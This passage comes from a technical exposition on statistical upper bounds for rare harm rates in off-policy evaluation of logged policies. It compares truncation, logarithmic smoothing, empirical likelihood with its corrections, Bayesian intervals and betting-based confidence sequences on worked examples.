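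Thomas and colleagues show that a lower bound on the average of a nonnegative reward remains valid even if the logging policy never takes some of the target policy's actions, because the weighted average is then too low on average. When the lower bound is on the rate of safe outcomes, it counts every unlogged action as harmful. A direct upper bound on harm would omit those actions' harm and could be far too low.

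The drawback is that chance variation in the weights now affects the bound. When harm is rare, w(1 − Y) is nearly the same as w, whose variance is E[w²] − 1. In the example, that variance is 99, while the variance of wY at a harm rate of 0.001 is about 0.1. Most of the uncertainty comes from how many times the logging policy happened to choose the relevant action, which is unrelated to whether the action is dangerous.

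The main term in a bound of this type is √(2 × 99 × ln(1/α)/n), which is 0.077 for the example log. A bound of roughly 0.08 is more than 25 times the exact bound, though both use the same 1,000 harmless entries. The gap also closes slowly, because the bound through safe outcomes shrinks in proportion to √(E[w²]/n), while the direct bound shrinks in proportion to W/n as long as no relevant harm appears. Reducing the main term to 0.003 would take about 66 million requests.

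An analyst with the full log can use either approach. If the operator stored only the weighted safe outcomes, the direct bound may be unavailable.

Some policies have no maximum weight. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, give the example of actions drawn from a normal distribution, such as a continuous dose. If the target policy's doses are more spread out than the logging policy's, the weights can be arbitrarily large. Hoeffding's inequality then gives no bound. Their alternative requires only a finite, known value of E[w²], and its margin below the weighted average is

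√( (1 − α) E[w²] / (αn) )

It gives an upper bound on harm of 0.14 when applied to the safe outcomes in the example log. But the margin grows quickly as the error probability α falls. At 99.9% confidence the margin is about 1, so the bound is useless. The exact binomial bound rises only from 0.0030 to 0.0069 because it depends on the logarithm of α.

### Truncating large values

The ordinary empirical-Bernstein inequality still requires W when it is used as a lower bound. Thomas and colleagues removed that requirement by truncating large values. They replace each weighted reward x with the smaller of x and a threshold c, then apply the inequality as if c were the maximum. For one logging policy and one threshold, the lower bound is

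L = (1/n) Σᵢ min(xᵢ, c) − √( 2s² ln(2/α) / n ) − 7c ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

where s² is the sample variance of the truncated values. Truncation can only reduce the mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the original one. This argument fails for an upper bound on harm, because truncating the heaviest harms could hide exactly the cases that matter.

A high threshold c makes the last term large, and a low one discards too much of the reward. The threshold must also be independent of the data used to compute the bound, so the researchers chose it using one twentieth of the records and computed the bound from the rest. The rewards must be nonnegative and the records independent, but the records may come from several logging policies.

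Truncation gave a much tighter bound on the mountain-car data, where the largest possible weighted result was far above any observed. The average weighted result was 0.191. From 100,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of about −5.8 million and the ordinary empirical-Bernstein inequality gave about −130,000, although the true value cannot be negative. Truncation gave 0.154, with the best threshold near 100. Anderson's inequality, which uses the whole observed distribution and also does not depend on the maximum weight, gave 0.055, but it requires all the records to come from one logging policy.

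They also tested the method on simulated advertising, using a simulator that Adobe trained on data from a large company's website. Under the old policy, users clicked after about 0.38% of decisions. The old policy's true value was 0.0765 clicks over 20 decisions, and the new policy's was about 0.086. With 2 million simulated users, the new policy's 95% lower bound was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With 5 million, it was 0.0803.

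Clicks are about as rare as the harms considered here, but the researchers computed a lower bound on the click rate. To get an upper bound on the rate of a rare harm, the analyst has to apply the method to safe outcomes, which are very common. Truncation doesn't help in the example log because every relevant entry has the same weight. The best threshold is 100, and after setting aside one twentieth of the log, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 0.097.

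### A self-normalized bound

Self-normalization removes the part of this error that comes from chance variation in the average weight, so a guaranteed bound built on the self-normalized estimate might seem much more promising.

Kuzborskij and colleagues derived such a bound. Writing v̂ for the self-normalized estimate of the average reward, the lower bound is

L = B (v̂ − ε) − √(x / (2n)), with x = ln(2/α)

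If v̂ − ε or the final result is negative, the formula replaces it with zero. The factor B, which is at most 1, corrects for the bias of self-normalization. The last term allows for the random mix of contexts. The main margin is

ε = √( 2(V + V̄) (x + ½ ln(1 + V/V̄)) )

V measures how much the estimate could change if the logging policy redrew one action at a time, and V̄ is its average over logs with the same contexts. Calculating them exactly can be very slow when there are many actions, so both are approximated by repeatedly simulating the logging policy's choices. This requires the policy's probabilities for every action in every logged context, not just for the actions it took.

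The theorem also assumes that exactly one action in each context earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. This suits classification, where one label is correct, but not most harm data, where several actions may be safe in the same context, or none. If we ignore this problem, the formula gives an upper bound on harm of about 0.19 for the example log.

This is worse than the bounds without self-normalization because V depends on the weights but not on the outcomes. In the example, the self-normalized estimate has a small standard error because nearly all the outcomes are safe, and the formula doesn't use that fact. A direct upper bound on harm wouldn't solve this. The researchers say such a bound should be possible in principle, since their inequality works in both directions, but its main margin in the example would still be about 0.18.

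The bound was designed for choosing the best of several policies, and it did this well. In a synthetic test with five possible actions, it selected the best policy in every trial with logs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 entries, while every competing method made at least one mistake or couldn't select a policy. A separate test measured coverage on 100 generated logs of 10,000 entries each. The bound and the three other finite-sample bounds were below the true value every time, at every error probability tested, so the guarantee held but the bounds were more cautious than necessary.

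### Logarithmic smoothing

Truncation treats every value above the threshold as equal to the threshold. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, shrink large values gradually instead. For safe outcomes, their estimator replaces each x = w(1 − Y) with

(1/λ) ln(1 + λx)

where λ is a positive number that the analyst fixes in advance. Small values hardly change, but large ones grow only logarithmically. With λ = 0.01, a value of 1 becomes 0.995, a value of 100 becomes 69 and a value of 10,000 becomes 462.

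The guarantee has a short proof. Let S be the true safe rate. The average of 1 + λx is 1 + λS, so for n independent entries the product of these factors averages (1 + λS)^n. Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative quantity exceeds its average by a factor of 1/α or more with probability at most α. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

S ≥ (e^A − 1) / λ, where A = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + λxᵢ) − ln(1/α) / n

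with probability at least 1 − α. The maximum weight doesn't appear. The entries must be independent draws from one unchanging process, and the rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

Sakhi and colleagues compared the bounds on 11 classification datasets, using about 500 combinations of policies and noise levels, and theirs was the tightest overall. On a dataset of chess endgames with 256 log entries, it was 36% away from the true average reward, compared with 92% for an empirical-Bernstein bound with clipped weights and 100% for the bound of Kuzborskij and colleagues. With 16,384 entries, the gaps were 3.5%, 14% and 26%. In 110 policy-selection tests, the policy with the best guaranteed reward was never worse than the one that produced the log.

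These results are good for rewards, but the same accuracy may be inadequate for rare harm. The policy in the chess test had an average reward of about 0.8, so even a 3.5% error is nearly 3 percentage points, which is almost 30 times a harm rate of 0.1%.

The upper bound on harm also depends on λ. The researchers used λ = 1/√n in their evaluation tests, which gives a bound of 0.14 for the example log. Setting λ to about 0.0008 lowers the bound to 0.075. The analyst can choose λ without looking at the outcomes, since the best value depends mainly on n, α and E[w²].

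The same proof also shows why the researchers' method works with safe outcomes and not directly with harm. For an upper bound on harm, the factors would be 1 − λwY, and Markov's inequality requires them to be nonnegative. This means that λ can be at most 1/W, so the analyst needs to know W after all. If the log contains no relevant harm, the resulting upper bound is

U = (1 − α^(1/n)) / λ

With λ = 1/W, this bound is 0.0030 for the example log, the same as the exact binomial bound. The same inequality gave 0.075 when applied to safe outcomes, so applying it to harm with a known W gives a bound 25 times lower. This choice of λ is risky because a single harm with the maximum weight would make one factor zero and the bound useless. Halving λ gives 0.0060 with no relevant harms and 0.0074 with one. Betting bounds use products of the same form but can change λ as the data arrive.

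The direct approach has an advantage in the example because W is only 100, but it gives a looser bound in the trial. There, W is 1,000 but E[w²] is only about 15, since very few subjects are in the high-risk group. With 100,000 subjects and λ = 0.002, logarithmic smoothing typically gives an upper bound of 0.030 if the log contains no treated high-risk subject, and 0.024 if it contains one who was unharmed. Random rounding usually gives 0.030, and the direct empirical-Bernstein bound is about 0.088.

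For logs with very few relevant harms, the bound through safe outcomes is lower than the direct bound roughly when W exceeds √(2n E[w²] / ln(1/α)). This threshold is about 2,600 in the example and 1,000 in the trial. It rises as the log grows, so the direct approach compares better with more data. With a million subjects in the trial, random rounding would typically give a bound of about 0.006, while the bound through safe outcomes would be about 0.011.

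## Empirical likelihood intervals

The guaranteed bounds used either weighted harms or weighted safe outcomes, and the two choices could give very different bounds for the same log. Empirical likelihood uses both, along with the requirement that the average weight be 1. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it as one of four ways to build intervals for off-policy evaluation, alongside the normal approximation, the bootstrap and concentration inequalities.

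On the example log, the empirical likelihood 95% upper bound is 0.00135, less than half the exact binomial bound of 0.0030. But no bound far below 0.0030 can guarantee 95% coverage on a log like this, so the tighter bound must come with reduced coverage.

### Which harm rates fit the log

The likelihood of a distribution is the probability it gives to the observed data. Most likelihood methods assume a family of distributions, such as the normal. Art Owen's empirical likelihood, which dates from 1988, considers every possible distribution instead.

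For off-policy evaluation, these are distributions over pairs of an importance weight and an outcome. The example needs only three kinds of pair: weight 0, weight 100 without harm, and weight 100 with harm. The average weight must be 1, so the pairs with weight 100 must have a total probability of 1%. If the target policy's harm rate is v, a share v of that 1% is harmful, and the three probabilities are 0.99, 0.01(1 − v) and 0.01v.

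The log contains 99,000 entries of the first kind, 1,000 of the second and none of the third. Its likelihood is

0.99^99,000 × [0.01(1 − v)]^1,000

and v affects only the factor (1 − v)^1,000. The likelihood is highest at v = 0. At v = 0.001 it is 37% of that maximum, and at v = 0.01 it is 0.004%. A harm rate of 0.1% is therefore quite compatible with the log, while 1% is not.

When weights vary, many distributions share the same harm rate, and the method uses the one that fits the log best. The result is the profile likelihood, here on a logarithmic scale:

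L(v) = max over Q of { Σᵢ log Q(wᵢ, Yᵢ) : E_Q[w] = 1, E_Q[wY] = v }

The drop D(v) is the maximum value of L, minus L(v). The interval contains every v with D(v) at most a cutoff c, and the upper bound is the largest such v.

Ouyang, Gong and Bondell (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood*, point out that the condition on the average weight makes the bounds on harm and safety consistent. The upper bound on the harm rate equals 1 minus the lower bound on the safe rate. With this condition, chance variation in the number of relevant entries has little effect on the bound. With 970 harmless relevant entries instead of 1,000, the upper bound rises only from 0.00135 to 0.00139.

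### The cutoff

Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that for ordinary likelihoods, twice the drop in log-likelihood from its maximum to its value at the true parameter follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. With one unknown quantity, this is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. Owen showed that the same holds for empirical likelihood, which doesn't assume a family of distributions.

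The 95% quantile of this chi-squared distribution is 3.84, so the cutoff for a two-sided 95% interval is half of that, 1.92. For a one-sided 95% upper bound, the analyst can take the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval, which allows a 5% chance of error on each side. The cutoff for the 90% interval is 1.645²/2, or 1.35.

In the example, D(v) = −1,000 × ln(1 − v). Setting D(v) to 1.35 gives an upper bound of 0.00135, while the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 0.0019.

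The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation in a finite log. Karampatziakis and colleagues, who applied empirical likelihood to contextual bandits in 2020, state that the coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also prove a result for finite logs, but it limits the bias of an estimate and not the coverage of the interval. For the difference between the values of the target and logging policies, the bias is at most

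10√(W/n) + 16W/n

This is 0.33 for the example log, which is much too large to be useful when harm is rare.

### Probability on a pair the log does not contain

A simpler version of empirical likelihood divides all the probability among the entries in the log. It would fail on the example, where wY is zero for every entry. Every reweighting would average zero, so the upper bound would be zero at any confidence level.

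The solution is to allow some probability on outcomes that have not occurred. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (Cappé, Garivier and colleagues, 2012) does this for the ordinary bandit problem, in which an algorithm tries actions and learns from their rewards. In computing the upper bound on an action's average reward, the largest possible reward can receive some probability even if the action has never earned it.

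For the harm rate, the corresponding value is the maximum weight W together with harm. If a distribution gives this pair probability p, the observed entries share the remaining 1 − p, and the log-likelihood falls by about np. A cutoff of c therefore allows p to be about c/n, which adds about cW/n to the harm rate. In the example, this gives the bound of 1.35 × 100/100,000 = 0.00135.

The condition on the average weight can also force the distribution to include weights that are missing from the log. In the trial with weights of 1,000 for treated high-risk subjects and 5 for other treated subjects, suppose the log contains no treated high-risk subjects, 19,800 other treated subjects and 20 harms. The average weight is 0.99. The best-fitting distribution puts a little probability on the missing weight of 1,000, but the likelihood is the same whether those subjects are harmed or safe. The method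 therefore gives a range of best estimates, from 0.1% to 0.7%, instead of a single one.

The one-sided 95% upper bound for that log is about 0.017. If the log also contains one treated high-risk subject, who is unharmed, the bound falls to about 0.010. Logarithmic smoothing gave 0.030 and 0.024 in the same two cases, so the empirical likelihood bounds are tighter here, and both are still above the true rate of 0.002.

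The analyst must still supply the correct maximum weight, W. With W set to 5, the largest weight in the first log, the bound would be 0.0014, which is below the true rate. Setting W too high keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. If the analyst of the example log entered 200 instead of 100, the upper bound would double to 0.0027.

### The dual problem

Searching over every distribution sounds impossible, but the problem reduces to finding two numbers. These are the multipliers β, for the condition on the average weight, and τ, for the condition on the harm rate. For each trial value of v, the analyst maximizes

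ℓᵥ(β, τ) = Σᵢ log[ 1 + β(wᵢ − 1) + τ(wᵢYᵢ − v) ]

The expression in square brackets must not be negative for any possible entry, including those that the log does not contain. It is enough to check the smallest and largest weights, each with and without harm. If the smallest weight is 0, the four constraints are:

- weight 0, no harm: 1 − β − τv ≥ 0
- weight 0, harm: 1 − β − τv ≥ 0
- weight W, no harm: 1 + β(W − 1) − τv ≥ 0
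- weight W, harm: 1 + β(W − 1) + τ(W − v) ≥ 0

The constraints for weight 0 coincide because the outcome of an entry with no weight doesn't matter.

Once the analyst has the best multipliers, the probability of each logged entry is 1/n divided by its bracket. A pair outside the log can receive probability only if its bracket is exactly zero. In the example, the solution is

β = v / [W(1 − v)] and τ = −1 / [W(1 − v)]

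The bracket is then 1 for entries with weight 0 and 1/(1 − v) for the relevant entries. It is 0 for the unobserved pair of weight 100 and harm, so that pair can have positive probability. The sum of the logarithms is −1,000 × ln(1 − v), the same drop as before.

For a general log, the analyst can find the upper bound by bisection:

1. Maximize Σᵢ log[1 + β(wᵢ − 1)] over β alone. This gives the value for the best-fitting distribution, whatever its harm rate.
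2. Choose a trial value of v halfway between a harm rate that the log supports and one that it rules out. The search can start with the estimated harm rate and 1.
3. Maximize ℓᵥ over both multipliers and subtract the result of step 1. The difference is D(v).
4. Keep v if D(v) is at most the cutoff and rule it out otherwise. Then return to step 2 with the narrower range.

Twenty rounds locate the upper bound to within about one millionth. Each round solves a convex problem, so any local maximum the solver finds is also the global maximum.

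Karampatziakis and colleagues also derive a faster method, which finds the lower end of a reward interval by solving one convex problem with three variables. Applying this method to safe outcomes gives the upper bound on harm. Another of their variants replaces the likelihood with a squared distance. Its closed formula uses the number of entries and five running totals, so the operator does not need to keep the full log.

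The dual form also helps when the logging policy changes over time. If a company updates its policy every week using the data collected so far, the log entries are no longer independent draws from one process. *Dual Likelihood* (Mykland, 1995) develops the method for quantities whose average is zero given everything that came before. Both w − 1 and wY − θ have this property if the software records the propensities correctly and the harm rate stays the same. The chi-squared approximation still holds under mild conditions, although the search over distributions no longer describes how the log arose. *Empirical likelihood for martingale differences* (Schick, 2026) extends results of this kind to some processes in which the next state depends on the current one.

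### The 2020 experiments

Karampatziakis and colleagues tested the interval on 40 public classification datasets, using up to 10,000 examples from each. They turned each dataset into a bandit problem by treating a predicted label as an action and a correct prediction as a reward. They trained the logging policy on one fifth of the examples and the target policy on three fifths, and used the remaining fifth as the log. They redrew the logged actions 60 times per dataset, which gave 2,400 nominal 95% intervals.

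| Interval | Average coverage | Median width relative to empirical likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood | 97.5% | 1 |
| Normal | 91.2% | 0.99 |
| Binomial | 99.6% | 2.89 |

The empirical likelihood intervals were about as wide as the normal ones but contained the true value more often. The binomial intervals had even better coverage but were nearly three times as wide.

Because the datasets contain the correct label for every example, the researchers could calculate each target policy's true value. They did this on the same examples that formed the log, so the contexts did not vary between repetitions, although the intervals allow for random contexts as well as random actions. This probably made the coverage of all three methods look somewhat better than it would be on new requests.

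A second experiment used synthetic logs with weights of 0, 2 or 1,000. The average squared weight was 100, so a weight of 1,000 appeared about once in 10,000 entries. Over 10,000 simulated environments, empirical likelihood intervals averaged at least 95% coverage at every log size tested. They were useful with fewer than 1,000 entries, where the binomial interval had hardly begun to narrow. The normal interval usually had less than 95% coverage, and at some log sizes it was also wider on average.

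These results are encouraging for average rewards, but they contain almost no information about rare harm. The researchers drew each policy's true value uniformly between 0 and 1. Only about 10 of the 10,000 environments would have had a true value below 0.1%, so the method could have failed in all of them and average coverage would have dropped by just 0.1 percentage points. The researchers also measured two-sided coverage, which counts both lower bounds that are too high and upper bounds that are too low as errors, although only upper bounds that are too low would make an operator underestimate harm.

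### Coverage when harm is rare

If every weight is either 0 or W, the coverage for rare harm is easy to calculate. Suppose k of N relevant entries end in harm. The part of the log-likelihood that depends on v is

k ln(v) + (N − k) ln(1 − v)

This is the likelihood for a binomial count, so empirical likelihood and the exact binomial bound use the same information and differ only in how they choose the cutoff.

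When k is zero, a cutoff of c gives

U = 1 − e^(−c/N) ≈ c/N

If the true harm rate is just above U, the bound is too low whenever the log contains no relevant harm, which happens with probability (1 − U)^N = e^(−c). With the chi-squared cutoff of 1.35, this probability is 26%, about five times the nominal 5%.

The one-sided 95% bound is thus about 1.35/N, where the exact bound is 3.0/N. At a true harm rate of 1.4/N, it misses about 25% of the time. These are the 95% upper bounds for a log with 1,000 relevant entries:

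| Relevant harms | Normal | Empirical likelihood | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0014 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.0036 | 0.0047 |
| 5 | 0.0087 | 0.0096 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

The bounds from empirical likelihood always lie between the other two, and by ten relevant harms the choice of method matters little. The table below gives the resulting coverage, still with 1,000 relevant entries:

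| True harm rate | Normal | Empirical likelihood | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.14% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| 0.3% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.4% | 91% | 91% | 98% |
| 1% | 93% | 93% | 97% |

Empirical likelihood clearly improves on the normal bound at 0.1%, since a log without relevant harm no longer gives a bound of zero. Between about 0.14% and 0.26%, however, the two have identical coverage, because both bounds are too low exactly when the log contains no relevant harm.

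An operator who tolerates a harm rate of 0.14% could use empirical likelihood to certify the policy from the example log. But a policy with a true harm rate of 0.15% would pass the same test in 22% of such logs, while the exact bound would never certify it at that tolerance.

A larger log only moves the problem to lower harm rates. With a million relevant entries, the bound for a log without relevant harm would be 1.35 in a million. If the true rate were 1.4 in a million, about 25% of logs would contain no relevant harm, and their bound would be too low. This is consistent with Wilks' theorem, which concerns a fixed harm rate and a growing log, where the number of relevant harms also grows and the approximation becomes accurate. An operator who collects more data to certify a lower rate may never have a log with many relevant harms.

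A stricter confidence level makes the relative error worse. At 99.9%, the cutoff is 4.77 and the empirical likelihood bound for the example log is 0.0048, compared with 0.0069 for the exact method. The empirical likelihood bound can miss the true rate 0.84% of the time, more than eight times the nominal 0.1%.

Coverage differs in the trial, where the upper bound is high mainly because the missing high-risk subjects might all have been harmed. In the example, the largest weight appears 1,000 times, so there is no missing group to raise the bound. A method that allows for missing weights can therefore still produce intervals that are too narrow when outcomes are rare.

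### Correcting the chi-squared approximation

The simplest fix is a larger cutoff. To reduce the error in the example to 5%, the analyst needs e^(−c) = 0.05, or c ≈ 3.0. Karampatziakis and colleagues use this cutoff, ln(1/α), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* and prove its coverage with a betting argument.

Statisticians have also developed corrections that stay closer to the chi-squared distribution. The Bartlett correction multiplies the drop by 1 − b/n, where b depends on the shape of the data's distribution. Liu and Chen (2010), in *Adjusted empirical likelihood with high-order precision*, give the formula for a mean:

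b = α₄/(2α₂²) − α₃²/(3α₂³)

Here α₂, α₃ and α₄ are the averages of the second, third and fourth powers of the deviation from the mean. The correction reduces the coverage error from order 1/n to order 1/n², so for ordinary data the error soon becomes very small as n grows.

For rare harm, b is large. With N relevant entries and an expected m relevant harms, b/N is about 1/(6m). Even if the analyst could calculate b from the true harm rate, the upper bound for a log with no relevant harms would rise only from 1.35/N to 1.52/N, and could still miss the true rate 22% of the time. But the analyst has to estimate b from the log, and when the log has no relevant harms, all the sample moments are zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

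Liu and Chen's theorem also excludes distributions whose values all lie on an evenly spaced grid. The example violates this condition because its variable can only be 0 or 100.

Another option is bootstrap calibration. The analyst resamples the log many times and, for each new log, calculates how far the likelihood drops at the original estimate. The 95th percentile of these drops replaces the chi-squared cutoff. *Empirical likelihood for Fréchet means on open books* (2024) notes that this method has the same order of error as the Bartlett correction and predicts that it will do considerably better in small and medium-sized samples.

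On the example log, it does worse than making no correction. As with the ordinary bootstrap, none of the new logs contains a relevant harm, so every drop is zero, which makes the cutoff and the upper bound zero too.

Adjusted empirical likelihood adds one artificial observation to the data. Liu and Chen use it because ordinary empirical likelihood, which puts probability only on the sample, sometimes has no solution at the true value. The likelihood ratio is then infinite, so no finite cutoff can bring the true value into the interval. If this happens in 37% of logs, neither the Bartlett correction nor the bootstrap can raise coverage above 63%.

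For a trial value v, the artificial observation lies on the opposite side of v from the sample mean and a times as far from v. Some set of probabilities on the observations therefore always gives a mean of v. But if all N relevant outcomes are harmless, the artificial observation must have probability 1/(1 + a) whatever v is, so the likelihood is the same for every v above zero. With 1,000 relevant entries and the conventional choice of a = ln(N)/2, the method rules out all of these values and again gives an upper bound of zero, while with a = N it rules out none of them.

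These corrections do work on less extreme data. *Empirical likelihood on the full parameter space* (2013) reports simulations at a nominal level of 95%. For one of the simulated distributions, the coverage was:

| Observations | Ordinary | Bartlett | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| 30 | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| 50 | 93% | 94% | 94% |

The corrections helped most in the smallest samples, but the figure of 100% is a warning sign. According to the article, the adjusted method is unsuitable at that sample size. The Bartlett figures use the theoretical value of b. With an estimated value, coverage at 10 observations fell from 84% to 80%. A log with very few relevant harms poses much the same difficulty as a sample of 10, even if it contains 100,000 entries.

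### A Bayesian version

Ouyang and colleagues avoid the chi-squared approximation by treating the profile likelihood as an ordinary likelihood in a Bayesian analysis. The analyst chooses a prior distribution, which describes which harm rates are plausible before seeing the log, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, but this does not guarantee 95% coverage, so they checked coverage by simulation.

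They simulated a problem with ten actions, in which the logging policy chose uniformly at random, so the maximum weight was 10. The baseline policy split its choices among the three actions that looked best and had a true average reward of 0.75. The new policy always took the action that looked best and had a true average reward of 0.83. They used a flat prior, under which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and ran the simulation 10,000 times.

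In small logs, the chi-squared intervals contained the baseline's true value too often and the new policy's true value too rarely. The Bayesian intervals had coverage closer to the nominal level, and the chi-squared intervals were about 10% wider on average. Coverage approached the nominal level for all the intervals as the logs grew.

The undercoverage for the new policy conflicts with the more favourable results from 2020. One likely reason is that the new policy always takes a single action, so its weights are either 0 or 10, as in the example with 0 and 100. Many of its chi-squared intervals were much too narrow. The 2020 experiments averaged coverage over many policies and datasets, which can hide such a failure. Neither study tested rare outcomes, and a reward of 0.83 corresponds to a harm rate of 17%.

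The Bayesian bound for rare harm is nevertheless easy to derive when all weights are 0 or W. With a flat prior and no relevant harms, the posterior is proportional to (1 − v)^N, and its 95% upper limit is

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/(N + 1)) ≈ 3.0/N

This is 0.0030 for the example log. The flat prior acts like one additional harmless entry, so whether or not the log contains relevant harms, the one-sided bound equals the exact binomial bound for N + 1 entries, and its coverage is almost as good. The change is small in the trial. For the log without treated high-risk subjects, the upper bound rises from about 0.017 to 0.018.

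The flat prior is very pessimistic about a policy that its designers believe to be safe. It gives an average harm rate of 50%, and only a 0.1% chance that the rate is below 0.1%. An operator might reasonably prefer a prior with an average of 0.1%. One such prior is proportional to (1 − v)^998, which has the same effect as adding 998 harmless relevant entries to the flat-prior analysis. With this prior, the upper bound for the example log would be 0.0015.

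The lower bound makes good use of what the operator already knows if that prior is well founded, but the operator cannot tell from the log if the prior is too optimistic. At a true harm rate of 0.16%, about 20% of logs with 1,000 relevant entries would contain no relevant harm and give a bound below the true rate.

The Bayesian approach can also compare two policies using the same log. Separate intervals for each policy do this poorly because the two estimates are correlated. Ouyang and colleagues demonstrated the comparison on data designed to mimic a trial of two diets for adolescents with obesity, counting a reduction in body mass index of more than 2.6 as a success. A rule that chose the diet based on four patient characteristics had an estimated success rate of 64%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 72%. The posterior probability that it beat random assignment by more than 10 percentage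 points was 92%. For a harm rate, the same calculation would give the probability that a new policy is safer than the current one, but with few relevant harms this probability would again depend heavily on the prior.

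## Betting bounds that can be checked as data arrive

The exact binomial bound has 95% coverage if the analyst calculates it once, on a log whose size does not depend on the results. An operator whose log grows every day may prefer to recalculate the bound each morning and deploy the new policy as soon as the bound is low enough. This practice, known as optional stopping, breaks the guarantee because every extra check is another chance for the bound to fall below the true harm rate by luck.

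Suppose the true harm rate is 0.3% and the operator recalculates the 95% bound after every relevant entry. In 5% of cases, the bound drops below 0.3% within the first 1,000 relevant entries. By 2,600, it has done so at least once in about 11% of cases, and this proportion keeps rising.

A confidence sequence gives a bound for every log size, with a probability of at least 1 − α that all the bounds are correct at once. So the operator can check the bound at any time, stop when the answer is clear, or collect more data after an inconclusive result. In *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, Karampatziakis and colleagues used an argument about gambling to construct the first confidence sequences they knew of for off-policy evaluation.

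### The sceptic's wealth

Imagine a sceptic who doubts that the target policy's harm rate is some candidate value v. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each log entry in turn. If the harm rate really is v, both w − 1 and wY − v average zero, so bets on them are fair. Before each entry, the sceptic chooses two stakes, λ₁ and λ₂, and the entry then multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wY − v)

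A negative λ₂ increases the sceptic's wealth when the log contains less weighted harm than expected under v. The stakes may depend on earlier entries but not on the next one. They must also keep the factor nonnegative for every possible entry, so the sceptic's wealth can fall to zero but not below it.

After t entries, the wealth is

K_t(v) = Πᵢ [1 + λ₁,ᵢ(wᵢ − 1) + λ₂,ᵢ(wᵢYᵢ − v)]

The analyst rejects v once this wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for 95% confidence. Each candidate value has its own sceptic, and the upper bound is the highest value not yet rejected. A rejected value stays rejected even if its sceptic later loses money.

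### Why the coverage holds

The bound can be too low only if the analyst rejects the true harm rate θ. Given everything in the log so far, the next factor for the sceptic betting against θ has an average of

1 + λ₁ × 0 + λ₂ × 0 = 1

The expected wealth after the next entry therefore equals the current wealth. A process with this property is called a martingale. In 1939, Jean Ville proved that if a martingale starts at 1 and never becomes negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

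To see why, suppose the sceptic stops betting once their wealth reaches 1/α. The bets are fair, so the average wealth is still 1 at any later time. If the chance of having reached 1/α exceeded α, those cases alone would bring the average above α × 1/α = 1, which is impossible. This holds for every log size, so it also limits the chance of ever reaching 1/α. Markov's inequality, which gave the guarantee for logarithmic smoothing, limits the wealth only at a single time chosen in advance.

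If the stakes are constant, the logarithm of the wealth is the dual function from empirical likelihood, with λ₁ and λ₂ in place of the multipliers β and τ and the same constraints. The empirical likelihood multipliers are the ones that best fit the finished log, whereas the sceptic must choose λ₁ and λ₂ before seeing the data. The log wealth must also reach ln(1/α), or 3.0, instead of the chi-squared cutoff of 1.35.

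### One bettor on the example log

The multipliers that solved the dual problem for the example log also work as constant stakes:

λ₁ = v / [W(1 − v)] and λ₂ = −1 / [W(1 − v)]

They depend only on v and W, so the sceptic can choose them before the first request. An entry with weight 0 then leaves the wealth unchanged, a relevant harmless entry multiplies it by 1/(1 − v), and a relevant harmful entry reduces it to 0, as in the dual problem.

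After N relevant entries without harm, the wealth is (1 − v)^(−N). It reaches 1/α when v is 1 − α^(1/N), which is about 3/N at 95% confidence. For the example log, this gives an upper bound of 0.0030, the same as the exact binomial bound. Unlike the binomial bound, it is valid however often the operator checks it.

These stakes also use the whole 5% error allowance. The sceptic betting against the true harm rate θ reaches a wealth of 20 only if roughly the first 3/θ relevant entries are all harmless, which happens about 5% of the time.

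However, a single relevant harm bankrupts every sceptic who bets this way, and the bound then stays where it was just before the harm, however much data arrives later. If the 500th relevant entry is the first harmful one, the upper bound remains at 0.0060 even if the next million are harmless. If the very first relevant entry is harmful, the bound remains at 1.

### Smaller stakes

A sceptic who stakes only a fraction c of these amounts still has some wealth left after a harm. A harmless relevant entry then multiplies the wealth by 1 + cv/(1 − v), and a relevant harm multiplies it by 1 − c. This amounts to betting that the harm rate is (1 − c)v, so staking the full amounts (c = 1) means betting that the policy never causes harm.

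No single fraction works well for every log. With c = 1/2, the bound never falls below about 1.39 times the observed harm rate, however long the log is. The sceptic can instead divide the initial wealth evenly among all fractions from 0 to 1 and let each share grow or shrink separately. The total wealth is still a martingale, so the proof doesn't change.

These are the 95% upper bounds for a log with 1,000 relevant entries:

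| Relevant harms | Exact binomial, checked once | Half staked | Wealth spread over all fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0060 | 0.0045 |
| 1 | 0.0047 | 0.0073 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.022 |

In this table, spreading the wealth across bets makes the bound 30% to 50% higher than the exact one, but it lets the operator check the bound as often as they like without having to guess how many harms will occur.

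Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, used a similar mixture to bound rewards from below. Their mixture comes from Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, a 1991 investment strategy, and puts more of the wealth near the two extremes. With it, the harm bound for the example log would be 0.0042. Calculating the mixture's wealth for general weights takes time proportional to the square of the log's length, so their experiments used a shortcut, which divides the wealth of the best constant fraction in hindsight by √(π(n + 1)). For the example log, the divisor is about 560, which raises the upper bound to 0.0093. The shortcut loosens the bound this much because the divisor counts all 100,000 entries, although only 1,000 of them matter.

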